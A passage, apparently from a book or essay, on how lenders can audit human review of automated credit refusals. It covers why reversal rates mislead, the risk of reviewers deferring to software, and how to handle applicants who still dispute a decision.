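A lender can raise its reversal rate by making reviews harder to get, even though more wrong refusals then stand. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 ask for a review, as do 30 of the people it was right to refuse. If the reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and none of the right ones, they change 24 of 60 decisions, or 40%, and 76 wrong refusals stand. Now suppose the lender requires a long form to request a review, so that only 10 of the wrongly refused applicants and two of the others ask. The reviewers then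 change eight of 12 decisions, or 67%, but 92 wrong refusals stand.

A very low rate is just as ambiguous. The lender's decisions may be good, or its reviewers may approve whatever the software recommends. A reviewer who sees the refusal first could easily repeat the software's mistakes, as people did in the house-price experiment when they saw the program's prediction. The lender could ask her to judge the file before she sees the software's decision. It could also give her some past cases that it knows the software got wrong, and count how many she catches.

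If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the applicant may still not accept it. The lender should give her the reviewer's reasons and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, as CK did. The software can then stop explaining unless she brings new evidence or asks a new question. It should record that she disagrees with the decision, so that later readers don't assume she didn't understand it.
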